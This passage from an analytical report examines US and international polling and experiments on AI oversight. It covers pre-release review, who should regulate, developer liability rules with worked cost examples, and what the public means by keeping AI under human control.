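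#### How much the wording mattered

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and oversight won every time.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Should companies have to run safety tests before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
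| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Should there be a formal review before release? | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Should government experts test models for national security risks? | 59% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the majority doesn't depend on how one question was worded. But the questions are about different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. A law requiring companies to run safety tests got 71% support, while testing by government experts got 59%. Some voters may care more about making tests compulsory than about having officials run them.

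The 78% figure is probably partly due to how the options were worded. The guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but the option without regulation mentioned no benefit, such as cheaper or faster innovation. The institute says most of its forced-choice questions set each option against its strongest objection, but neither this question nor the one on required review does so in the published wording.

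The institute also says it used split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question. However, the published results give no separate sample sizes for the questions on formal review, required review and government-led standards, so it seems everyone answered all three. If they answered in the published order, they had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks shortly before choosing between required and voluntary review.

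A cleaner test compared a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, worded almost identically each time, with two different alternatives. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. An activist could quote the 63% as support for a ban, and a company could quote the 21% as rejection of one. Most of the 63% seem to want some kind of rule and will accept a ban if they can't get guardrails.

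### The power to block a release

A reviewer who can only advise has to rely on the developer's conscience or bad publicity to influence a release. In mid-June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults and found that 89% supported independent review before deployment and 80% would let the federal government block a release. At least 69% must therefore support both. The nine-point difference might come from people who want an outside opinion but not a government veto, though the two questions also differ in who would act.

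The wording makes the veto easy to accept, because the government could use it only if a system "is found to pose a risk". But every powerful model poses some risk. One supporter might expect the government to block GPT-6 Astra because its refusals sometimes failed in OpenAI's test, while another might reserve the veto for a model that could shut down a power grid.

In an older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% of respondents preferred an approach in which a company could release a new model only after a government board had certified its handling of extreme risks. The alternatives ranged from a pause to free development, so voters who wanted rules but no licensing board may have chosen this approach because no other option was closer to their view.

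The power to demand repairs is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. University of Maryland researchers found that 78% of respondents, up from 77% in 2024, favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Support was 82% among Republicans and 78% among Democrats. This power comes too late to stop a release, but officials who can order repairs may not need to predict every fault in advance. It would do little about model weights that people have already downloaded.

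### State, national or international rules

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters who should regulate AI while there is no federal law on it. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let states set their own rules without that limit, 16% would bar states from regulating it, and 14% were unsure. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar states from regulating AI.

The institute adds the first two groups together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could as accurately have added the 50% to the 16% and reported that two-thirds would have federal law eventually replace state rules. A proposal to override state laws immediately has little support, but one that offers a federal law in exchange may have much more. The question leaves out how strict that law would be, which matters to anyone who fears that a weak federal rule would replace a strong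 state one.

Support for international rules depends on what people think they would give up. In the same survey, 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% were opposed. The question gave arguments on both sides, including that China might continue without restrictions. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, only 49% chose international coordination on AGI (AI that matches humans across most tasks), while 41% chose the United States keeping full control of its course.

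The parties also divide more sharply when voters have to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. In the institute's survey, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported shared standards. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported a May poll of 1,002 registered voters in which six in ten Democrats preferred coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred independence. A Republican may support an agreement on testing but reject one that lets foreign officials delay an American model.

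### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults about institutions rather than policies. They ran the survey in March and April 2025 through the American Life Panel, which belongs to the research organisation RAND, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated the monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10.

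Respondents then chose from a randomly ordered list of names whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The paper explains what each option might mean in practice.

| Option | How it might work | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A federal agency licenses those who may run powerful models | It can enforce strict safety and security conditions |
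| Foreign government | US companies follow another country's licensing rules | Trade or access to a foreign market may require it |
| Multinational partnership | An international body keeps a register and inspects training sites | Companies can't escape by moving to a country with weaker rules |
| Public-private partnership | The government licenses models that companies and universities run together | It joins public authority to industry's expertise |
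| Private firms | Company boards review models under voluntary standards | The firms already run the systems |
| No oversight | Anyone with the weights and computing power can run a model | It leaves the most room for innovation |

The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose another option, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

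Their regression compares each option with "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes constant. For each extra point of importance people placed on oversight, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by 23% (a coefficient of 0.208, since *e*^0.208 = 1.23) and the odds of choosing the US government rose by 12%, while the odds for private firms fell by 9%. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds for the US government by 14% and for private firms by 11%, with no clear effect on the odds for partnerships. Concern about China therefore seems to increase support for American institutions, both public and private.

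Income and sex also mattered. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership were 2.9 times as high for people in households earning $100,000 or more as for those in households earning under $25,000. Men's odds of choosing a partnership were about 2.6 times women's, as were their odds of choosing private firms. A panel of well-paid men might therefore recommend a partnership with industry and overestimate how many other people would trust it.

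The question is a poor guide to who people think should approve a release, because operating a system is a different job from checking it. Few people who want the government to inspect airlines also want it to fly the planes. A respondent who wanted developers to keep their models and the government to have a veto over releases had no obvious answer to choose, except perhaps a public-private partnership. Partnerships may have been popular partly because respondents wanted to divide the work.

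### An experiment with random proposals

People who ask for government rules might want safety and assume that only a government would provide it. A conjoint experiment can help separate support for a rule's purpose from support for whoever sets it, because it varies the two independently.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features, and a computer chose each one at random:

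- its purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation;
- government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply at the national or international level.

To measure the effect of a safety purpose, the researchers subtract the share of innovation proposals that people chose from the share of safety proposals that they chose. Governments wrote about half of the proposals in each set, and about half in each set were international, so those features cancel out and the difference must come from the purpose. The researchers measure the effects of the other two features in the same way.

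| Area | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Workplace | +12.1 | +0.6 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Policing | +11.8 | +4.6 | +1.6 |
| Warfare | +13.7 | +3.4 | +5.0 |

The numbers are percentage points. They look small partly because a feature can't affect the choice when both proposals share it. There are eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with itself. A safety proposal therefore had seven possible opponents, of which three were also for safety and four were for innovation. Safety proposals won 56.3% of the time overall. They must win half of the contests among themselves, so their success rate *q* against innovation follows from

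3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *q* = 56.3%

which gives *q* ≈ 61%. By the same calculation, a government proposal beat one from technology firms only about 52.5% of the time.

The contrast is clearer in the American results, where a rule's purpose mattered much more than who wrote it. Safety added 16.8 points, while government authorship added only 2.8. The researchers' model predicts that Americans would choose a national safety rule written by technology firms about 57% of the time and a national innovation rule written by the government about 43%.

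This seems to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's result, in which people preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. But the institute's question let people suspect that companies would write lenient rules for themselves, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg told them what each rule was for. If people had doubted that firms would write rules for safety, a stated safety purpose should have raised support noticeably more when the government wrote the rules than when firms did. The difference was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant, although it was 2.3 points and significant in a more detailed model. Either people trusted firms to some extent, or they accepted the stated purpose as true, which they could not do with a real company.

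The preference for government authority also varied by country. It was strongest in China, at about 10 points, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones. Safety led in every country, though its lead in China and India was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

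People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job gave safety 8.5 points less weight and government authority 8.6 points more weight than people with none of these. Officials and executives who write AI rules probably belong to the first group, so they may spend more effort than the public would on who holds authority and less on how safe the result is.

Respondents picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, which suggests that some chose rather casually. This 11.6-point lead over the second proposal is almost as large as the effect of safety. Because the order was random, the preference for the first proposal did not favour any feature. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

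A bigger difficulty is that none of the proposals was about releasing a frontier model. They covered uses such as cameras that recognise faces and drones that choose targets, and their features did not include an independent reviewer or a power to block. The workplace result may be the closest to an ordinary commercial release, since companies would be the main users, and in that case people did not clearly prefer government over firms. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals is more like the policing and warfare cases.

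### Trust in the people who would do the reviewing

Most voters want mandatory government review, but few trust the likely reviewers. The Quinnipiac poll found little trust in the leaders of AI firms, and Diffusion's UK survey found little in the government. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reported that only 15% of the nearly 52,000 Americans Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make key decisions, a low figure that Anthropic had no obvious reason to want.

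The parties don't inspire much confidence either. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters viewed Donald Trump unfavourably, and 56% viewed Joe Biden unfavourably. Among Democrats, 94% disapproved of how Trump was doing his job, but 70% wanted companies to submit their models to the federal government he leads, so at least 64% held both opinions. They may be thinking of civil servants or later governments rather than the president, or they may trust companies less.

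Support may depend partly on the current government, though. When the institute described government experts already testing models with the big companies, 56% of Democrats were supportive, compared with 65% of Republicans. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of required review. The gap on testing could be due to chance, and Republicans may also have responded to the emphasis on national security.

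In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) found a similar mismatch years before ChatGPT. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and first published the results in 2019. Of those surveyed, 82% supported careful management of AI or robots. Only 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. Respondents most trusted university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI.

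Zhang and Dafoe then tested whether trust in the people behind AI was associated with support for developing it. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found such a link, but they found no significant one. On a scale of support from −2 to +2, the coefficients for trust in companies, international bodies and US government bodies were all between −0.03 and +0.02.

The result is a reason not to assume that a trusted regulator would make people more favourable towards AI, but it isn't strong evidence that the two are unrelated. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and each person rated only five of the fifteen organisations. The model also used universities and non-profits as its reference group, so coefficients near zero may mean only that trust in companies mattered about as much as trust in universities. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and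 colleagues analysed, however, greater trust in AI companies was associated with less support for slowing AI down. Both results could be true, because a person can distrust a company and still want it to continue under supervision.

Zhang and Dafoe cite research suggesting that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust big companies. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore still want it to supervise AI if they distrust companies more. Lundgren and Tallberg's results partly fit this explanation. People who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly, and people who trusted technology companies preferred them less strongly. But even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred the government, so relative trust can't be the whole explanation. Some people may think that whoever profits from a product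 shouldn't judge it, even if they are honest.

### The case for each reviewer

#### Companies

A developer can test a model during training, long before outsiders could see it. Its engineers know which faults earlier versions had and can fix new faults the same day. An inspector who arrives just before the release would be too late to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Company review also means that fewer people learn dangerous details, such as a working method of attack.

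The 71% support for compulsory safety tests partly fits this case, since companies would run the tests. The 62% to 24% vote against company-led standards is evidence that most people don't want companies to set the pass mark too. Apart from public opinion, the strongest evidence against this case would be that outside testers with the same model and the same amount of time regularly find serious faults that the developer missed or played down.

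#### Independent reviewers

An independent laboratory can hire specialists and has no product to sell or election to win. It can test models from several companies in the same way, which makes the results easier to compare. It could also work for several countries at once, so developers wouldn't need a separate test in each. Verasight found 89% support for this idea, and Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found majorities in favor of testing by independent experts.

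But Gallup also found majorities for government regulation and for shared rules among companies, so this support doesn't show that people prefer independent reviewers to those options. Verasight's question also didn't specify who would choose and pay the reviewers. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who fails a model may lose the next contract. If support fell steeply when a survey explained this, the 89% would mostly be support for the word "independent". Evidence that auditors who depend on a developer for work approve more models would weaken the case for independent reviewers even more.

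#### Governments

Only a government can require every developer to seek approval and punish one that releases a model without it. It may also have secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that no private laboratory could get. Voters can remove the politicians in charge of it, but not a company's board or an auditor.

That last advantage is also a risk, because a new president could approve models from friendly companies and delay others. In the January Fox News poll, confidence in federal regulation of AI was highest among the president's supporters. But many Democrats want required review under Trump, which is evidence that support can survive a disliked president. A survey of the same people before and after a change of president would test this properly. If Democrats and Republicans swapped sides, it would mean that support for government review was mostly support for whoever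 was in power.

A law could also divide the work. Companies would run the first tests, independent laboratories would check them, and a government agency could block the release if the company and the laboratory disagreed. The agency could pay the laboratories from a fee on all developers, so that no company chose its own examiner. This would answer some of the objections to each reviewer, but it would take longer than review by any one of them. The fee and the delay would burden small developers most.

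## Who should pay when a released model does harm

Even a strict reviewer will sometimes approve a model that later does harm, and someone then has to bear the loss. People who tell a pollster that developers should be accountable could have any of several rules for who pays in mind.

### The rules people might mean

Under fault-based liability, a developer pays only if its failure to take reasonable care contributed to the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no US jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. Under the European rule, victims must still show that the product was defective.

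Two US senators, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, want American law to treat AI systems as products. Hawley compared the idea to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Under their AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable for careless design, missing warnings, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill therefore combines fault-based and strict liability.

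Others would make the user pay, or the company that offers the model to users (the deployer). The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the maker of an electric motor can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* answers that a consumer chatbot is a finished product, shaped by thousands of design decisions, and that its maker usually controls it completely. This is a good answer for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but a weaker one for a model with open weights.

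Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance, so victims get paid even if the company goes bankrupt. Or they could exempt developers who pass an approved check from paying for harm the check failed to predict.

### A worked example

Suppose a criminal uses a released model to shut down a chain of hospitals, causing $100 million of harm. The criminal reached the model through a small company's app. The criminal has $1 million, the app company has $10 million, and the developer can pay any amount. If the developer was careless, a court puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the criminal. If the developer was careful, it puts all the fault on the criminal. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, after the criminal has paid $1 million.

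| Rule | Careless developer pays | Careful developer pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, each party owes only its own share | 30 | 0 | 69 if the developer was careless, 99 if careful |
| Fault-based, any party at fault can owe the full amount | 99 | 0 | 0 if careless, 99 if careful |
| Strict liability for the developer | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Strict liability with $50 million of insurance | 49, and its insurer 50 | 49, and its insurer 50 | 0 |
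| The deployer and user are liable | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Only the user is liable | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Protection after an approved check | 0 if it passed | 0 if it passed | 99 |

Lawyers call the rule in the second row joint and several liability. It protects victims when one of those at fault has no money, but a developer with 30% of the fault then pays almost everything.

These rules also affect what the developer does before release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections early. Suppose the chance of this attack is 2%, and extra tests and safeguards costing $1 million would cut it to 0.5%. They would reduce the expected loss by 1.5% × $100 million, or $1.5 million, so they are worth buying. A court would probably call a developer careless for skipping them. But the developer compares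 the $1 million only with the reduction in what it expects to pay itself.

| Rule | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, own share only | 2% × 30 = 0.60 | 1.00 | Skip them |
| Fault-based, full amount | 2% × 99 = 1.98 | 1.00 | Buy them |
| Strict liability | 1.98 | 1 + 0.5% × 99 = 1.50 | Buy them |
| Deployer or user liable | 0 | 1.00 | Skip them |

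Strict liability also gives a careful developer a reason to limit who gets the model, because the developer still expects to pay about $0.5 million for attacks that the safeguards don't stop. Under a fault-based rule, the victims bear that remaining risk. But strict liability works only if people can trace the harm to the model. If victims could trace only half of such attacks, the developer's expected cost would be $0.99 million without safeguards and $1.25 million with them, so it would skip the safeguards.

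Insurance matters most when the developer is small. Under strict liability, a start-up with $10 million would leave $89 million of the victims' losses unpaid, but only $39 million if it had the $50 million policy. The effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium falls when the developer adds safeguards, the developer has the same incentive to add them as under ordinary strict liability. If the insurer charges everyone $1 million, a large developer expects to pay $1.98 million without safeguards and $2.25 million with them.

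Protecting developers who pass a check gives them a strong reason to pass it but little reason to fix dangers it doesn't cover, so the value of the protection depends on how good the check is. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 sets a much lower requirement. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), it would protect developers who had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land reported that the bill covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The $100 million attack would fall outside it unless enough patients were killed or seriously injured.

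OpenAI endorsed the bill in April 2026 but told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability protection, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a competing bill, SB 3261, would widen liability to cover harms including a child's severe emotional distress, injury or death.

### Whom people blame

Some people blame the AI itself, which has no money. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 3,315 US residents from an online work platform each read about an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for AI and robots, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54).

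Respondents also doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to +2, they disagreed that it would deter future offences (−0.75) or satisfy the desire for retribution (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), although a machine without assets can't compensate anybody. They thought machines could learn from their wrongful actions (+0.55), so they might have meant punishment as correction. But the wish to punish correlated modestly with belief in deterrence (0.34) and not with belief in reform (−0.02).

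This experiment measured blame and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what people want from the developer of a frontier model. It does suggest that blaming an AI doesn't mean excusing the company, because respondents also thought the machines' makers and users were responsible and deserved punishment. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Cha, Lima and colleagues asked 572 people what users and developers should pay in 37 scenarios. Participants considered both legally responsible but expected developers to pay more.

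*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a newer experiment that is closer to the hospital example. Carro and Lagnado told 159 people in Britain and America about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In one version, a user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors despite finding in tests that it could attack banks. In the other, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the developer's role in causing the harm at about 78 in the first version and 82 in the second, which was not a significant difference.

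This suggests that a company can't escape blame by avoiding tests that might reveal a danger. However, the user's behaviour also differed between the two versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's behaviour. It also didn't test whether people would excuse a company that had passed an approved check, because neither version had a developer who tested thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

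#### When jurors can't blame the AI

Under current law, an AI can't be a defendant, so a jury has to put the blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and the loss of a company's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again.

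About 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks blamed the AI at least once. One of them gave the victim 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, this person gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The common American system reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, so after this change the victims of a $100 million harm would receive $15 million less. In a few states, a victim with any fault can get nothing.

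How often this happened depends on the comparison. Compared with the deployer taking over all of the AI's blame, the victim or user got extra blame in 73% of the 97 cases where people had blamed the AI. But removing one party would raise everyone else's share even if their relative blame stayed the same. After allowing for this, the victim or user still got extra blame in 27% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability for careless deployers and users could protect victims from part of this loss. In the hospital example, victims could then collect the criminal's unpaid share from a company at fault, but they wouldn't recover money they lost because jurors blamed them.

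### What polls found about developer liability

Much of the polling concerns SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, and would have let the state's attorney general sue if a lack of reasonable care led to serious harm. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on the bill several times. In July 2024, it asked 1,000 voters about the liability provision separately, with a margin of error of ±5.2 points (AIPI, *New Poll*, 2024). It asked about liability again in August (AIPI, *Poll*).

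Polls from 2025 asked about harm to consumers and children. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favors tighter rules for AI, sponsored one of them for its report *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin*.

| Poll | Sample | What people supported | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | 1,000 California voters | "Hold developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models" | 67% |
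| AIPI, August 2024 | 1,000 California voters | Establishing liability for catastrophic harm | 80% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Letting people harmed by faulty AI recommendations hold developers or deployers liable | 59% |
| The Argument, 2025 | US voters | Liability for companies if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm | 79% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | Americans | A right for families to sue if an AI product contributed to harm such as suicide in their child | 90% |

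Majorities support liability in every poll, but the polls ask about different harms and different companies. Demand Progress's poll combined developers and deployers in one option, so it can't show which of them people would rather sue. The other option was for Congress to protect AI companies even if their services helped someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. Even with that example, 20% chose protection and 21% were unsure.

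None of the questions separates fault-based from strict liability. Someone who would "hold developers liable" may assume that the developer did something wrong. In AIPI's July poll, 22% of voters were unsure, which is understandable when the question doesn't specify whether a careful company would have to pay.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposes SB 3444, told WIRED that 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). He gave no sample size or exact wording. "Exempt" makes the policy sound like a favour to companies, so people might answer differently if the question described protection from liability as a reward for passing a demanding safety test.

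#### How much costs matter

None of these questions mentioned what liability might cost the public. The best evidence on costs comes from polls on SB 1047 as a whole, which described the bill in very different terms.

| Sample | Benefits in the question | Costs in the question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,136 registered voters, 11–13 September 2024 | Tests and safeguards against catastrophe | None in the main description | 80% |
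| 1,018 likely California voters, 13–14 September 2024 | Protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons | Less competition and harm to open-source AI | 62% |
| 1,005 likely California voters, 9–12 August 2024 | None | Large fines for small start-ups and lost jobs | 28% |

YouGov ran the first poll for a group that supported SB 1047. The question appears in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), and Economic Security California Action publicised the result. The second poll is the fairest of the three because AIPI wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of the bill. It found that 25% of voters opposed the bill (AIPI, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

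In the third poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), 46% opposed the bill. Rosenblatt named no sponsor. The question included a warning that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", although the bill was aimed at developers of large models. An earlier question included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California. The result is better evidence that people dislike this description than that they dislike the bill.

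Support was 34 points lower on Rosenblatt's question than on the jointly written one. His question left out the benefits and added different costs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning costs alone. It also doesn't apply directly to liability, because fines for disobeying a regulator are different from compensation for victims.

A fair survey question about liability would mention the drawbacks people might notice. Developers who had to pay for bad medical advice might stop their models from giving any, even though a chatbot can save a life by sending someone to the emergency room, as The Argument points out. Liability might also raise prices and slow releases. People who support it in general might still reject it for services they use every day.

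### Instead of approval, or as well as approval

No poll or experiment appears to have directly measured whether people want liability to replace approval before release or to supplement it. The closest is AIPI's August 2024 poll, in which 17% of California voters agreed with a proposal to hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm, which AIPI attributed to Anthropic. Another 69% instead wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred.

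In the same poll, 80% wanted liability for catastrophic harm, so at least 49% wanted both liability and standards enforced in advance. In the Demand Progress poll, 76% wanted companies to prove safety before release and 59% supported liability, so at least 35% supported both. Many people therefore seem to want liability in addition to requirements that apply before harm occurs. But enforcing standards is not the same as approving each release, and neither poll measured whether people would give up one policy to get the other.

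It is also unclear which groups would do so. AIPI's July poll shows only who supports liability.

| Group | Support liability | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 9% |
| Independents | 59% | 13% |
| Republicans | 59% | 13% |
| Work in technology | 60% | 23% |
| Don't work in technology | 68% | 9% |

The parties differ mostly in how many of their supporters are unsure. Technology workers are more opposed to liability, but they might oppose requiring approval before release too, so their opposition doesn't show that they prefer one policy to the other. The people most likely to prefer liability to approval are probably those who would let developers release at their own pace and trust the courts to punish carelessness. People who worry about human extinction probably prefer approval, because compensation afterwards would be of little use to them, but both guesses need testing.

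A researcher could compare public support for approval and liability by randomly assigning people to rate one of four policies for a model that can help with cyberattacks: no new rule, approval before release, liability after harm, or both approval and liability. The descriptions should specify who approves the model, whether a careful developer still has to pay, and how much delay or extra cost to expect. A researcher could also add these features to a design like Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which left out liability.

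If *S* is the share of people who support each policy, the researcher would calculate

*I* = (*S*both − *S*approval) − (*S*liability − *S*neither)

The first bracket is the support that liability adds when approval is already in place, and the second is the support it adds on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that support is 20% for no new rule, 60% for approval alone, 50% for liability alone and 70% for both. Then *I* = 10 − 30 = −20 points. Liability would add 10 points with approval in place but 30 without it, so people would be treating the two as partial substitutes. An *I* near zero would mean that approval didn't change how much people valued liability. Comparing *I* across groups would show whether technology workers, for example, see the choice differently from everyone else.

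## Whether agreement on principles hides different readings

In polls on liability, large majorities supported making developers pay, although they may have had different rules in mind. People can differ even more in how they interpret broad principles. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed.

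This is only an apparent consensus until someone finds out whether people mean the same thing by it. Agreement on a sentence can hide disagreement in three ways:

- **Meaning.** One person is thinking of a machine that resists being switched off, another of a bank that lets software refuse loans.
- **Priority.** Two people mean the same thing, but one would delay a useful model by two years for it and the other by two weeks.
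- **Institution.** Two people want the same safeguard at the same price, but one wants a federal agency to apply it and the other trusts only an independent laboratory.

A clearer definition would expose a disagreement about meaning. It wouldn't help two people who understand each other perfectly and want different things.

### What people might mean by human control

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots turn on people. He was thinking of machines nobody can stop. Other surveys have used similar ideas of control to describe quite different wishes.

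When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Human control in this case means that a person checks each result. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about six in ten adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. This is control by the individual affected, who might want to stop an employer's software from reading their messages.

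The differences matter when a company wants to release a model. Suppose a new model obeys every order in its tests, including orders to shut down, and is very good at finding security flaws. The company could publish the weights or keep the model on its own servers.

| What "human control" means to someone | Publish the weights? | Offer it from the company's servers? |
|---|---|---|
| The model never resists the person running it | Yes, it passed the tests | Yes |
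| A person approves every important action | No, anyone could remove the approval step | Yes, if the service enforces approval |
| People decide how AI affects their own lives | Yes, they can run it on their own terms | Only if users can change or refuse its functions |
| An elected government can stop the model | No, nobody can recall the copies | Yes, if an agency can order a shutdown |
| No company or small group controls it | Yes | No, one company would decide who gets access |

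Two people who both call human control extremely important could therefore give opposite answers about the same release. These readings are illustrations, and no poll appears to have measured how many people hold each one. The AP-NORC question is slightly narrower because it assigns the task to the US government, but a government could try to ensure human control in any of the five senses.

People with opposite opinions may also agree with the same statement because its wording suits both. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 65.9% that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". At least a quarter must have agreed with both. An engineer might read the statement about limits as praise, and someone who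 worries about crossed boundaries might read it as a warning.

### What people would give up for it

Theusch's two fears require different rules. A self-driving truck that an operator can stop at any moment is under human control, but it still takes a driver's job. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and ensuring human control, and those shares were large enough that at least 60% of adults must have rated both highly. The poll can't show which of the two they would give up if they had to choose.

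Most adults also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The parties differ more on these goals, with Republicans more likely to stress growth and competition and Democrats the environment. A Republican and a Democrat who agree on human control may therefore disagree when it conflicts with one of these goals.

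The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports on research in which voters had to choose which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards economic disruption. This is compatible with the AP-NORC result, because a person can call two things very important and still rank one below the other.

Some goals conflict more directly. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans wanted AI development slowed, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, but a president who must decide whether to delay development by six months without knowing what China will do can't promise both.

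### Who should do the controlling

The December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development also asked who should oversee AI. According to Balara, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten didn't want regulation at all. No single overseer can have had a majority among the voters who preferred careful development, because even if everyone who chose the industry was in that group, they would make up about 35% of it (28/80).

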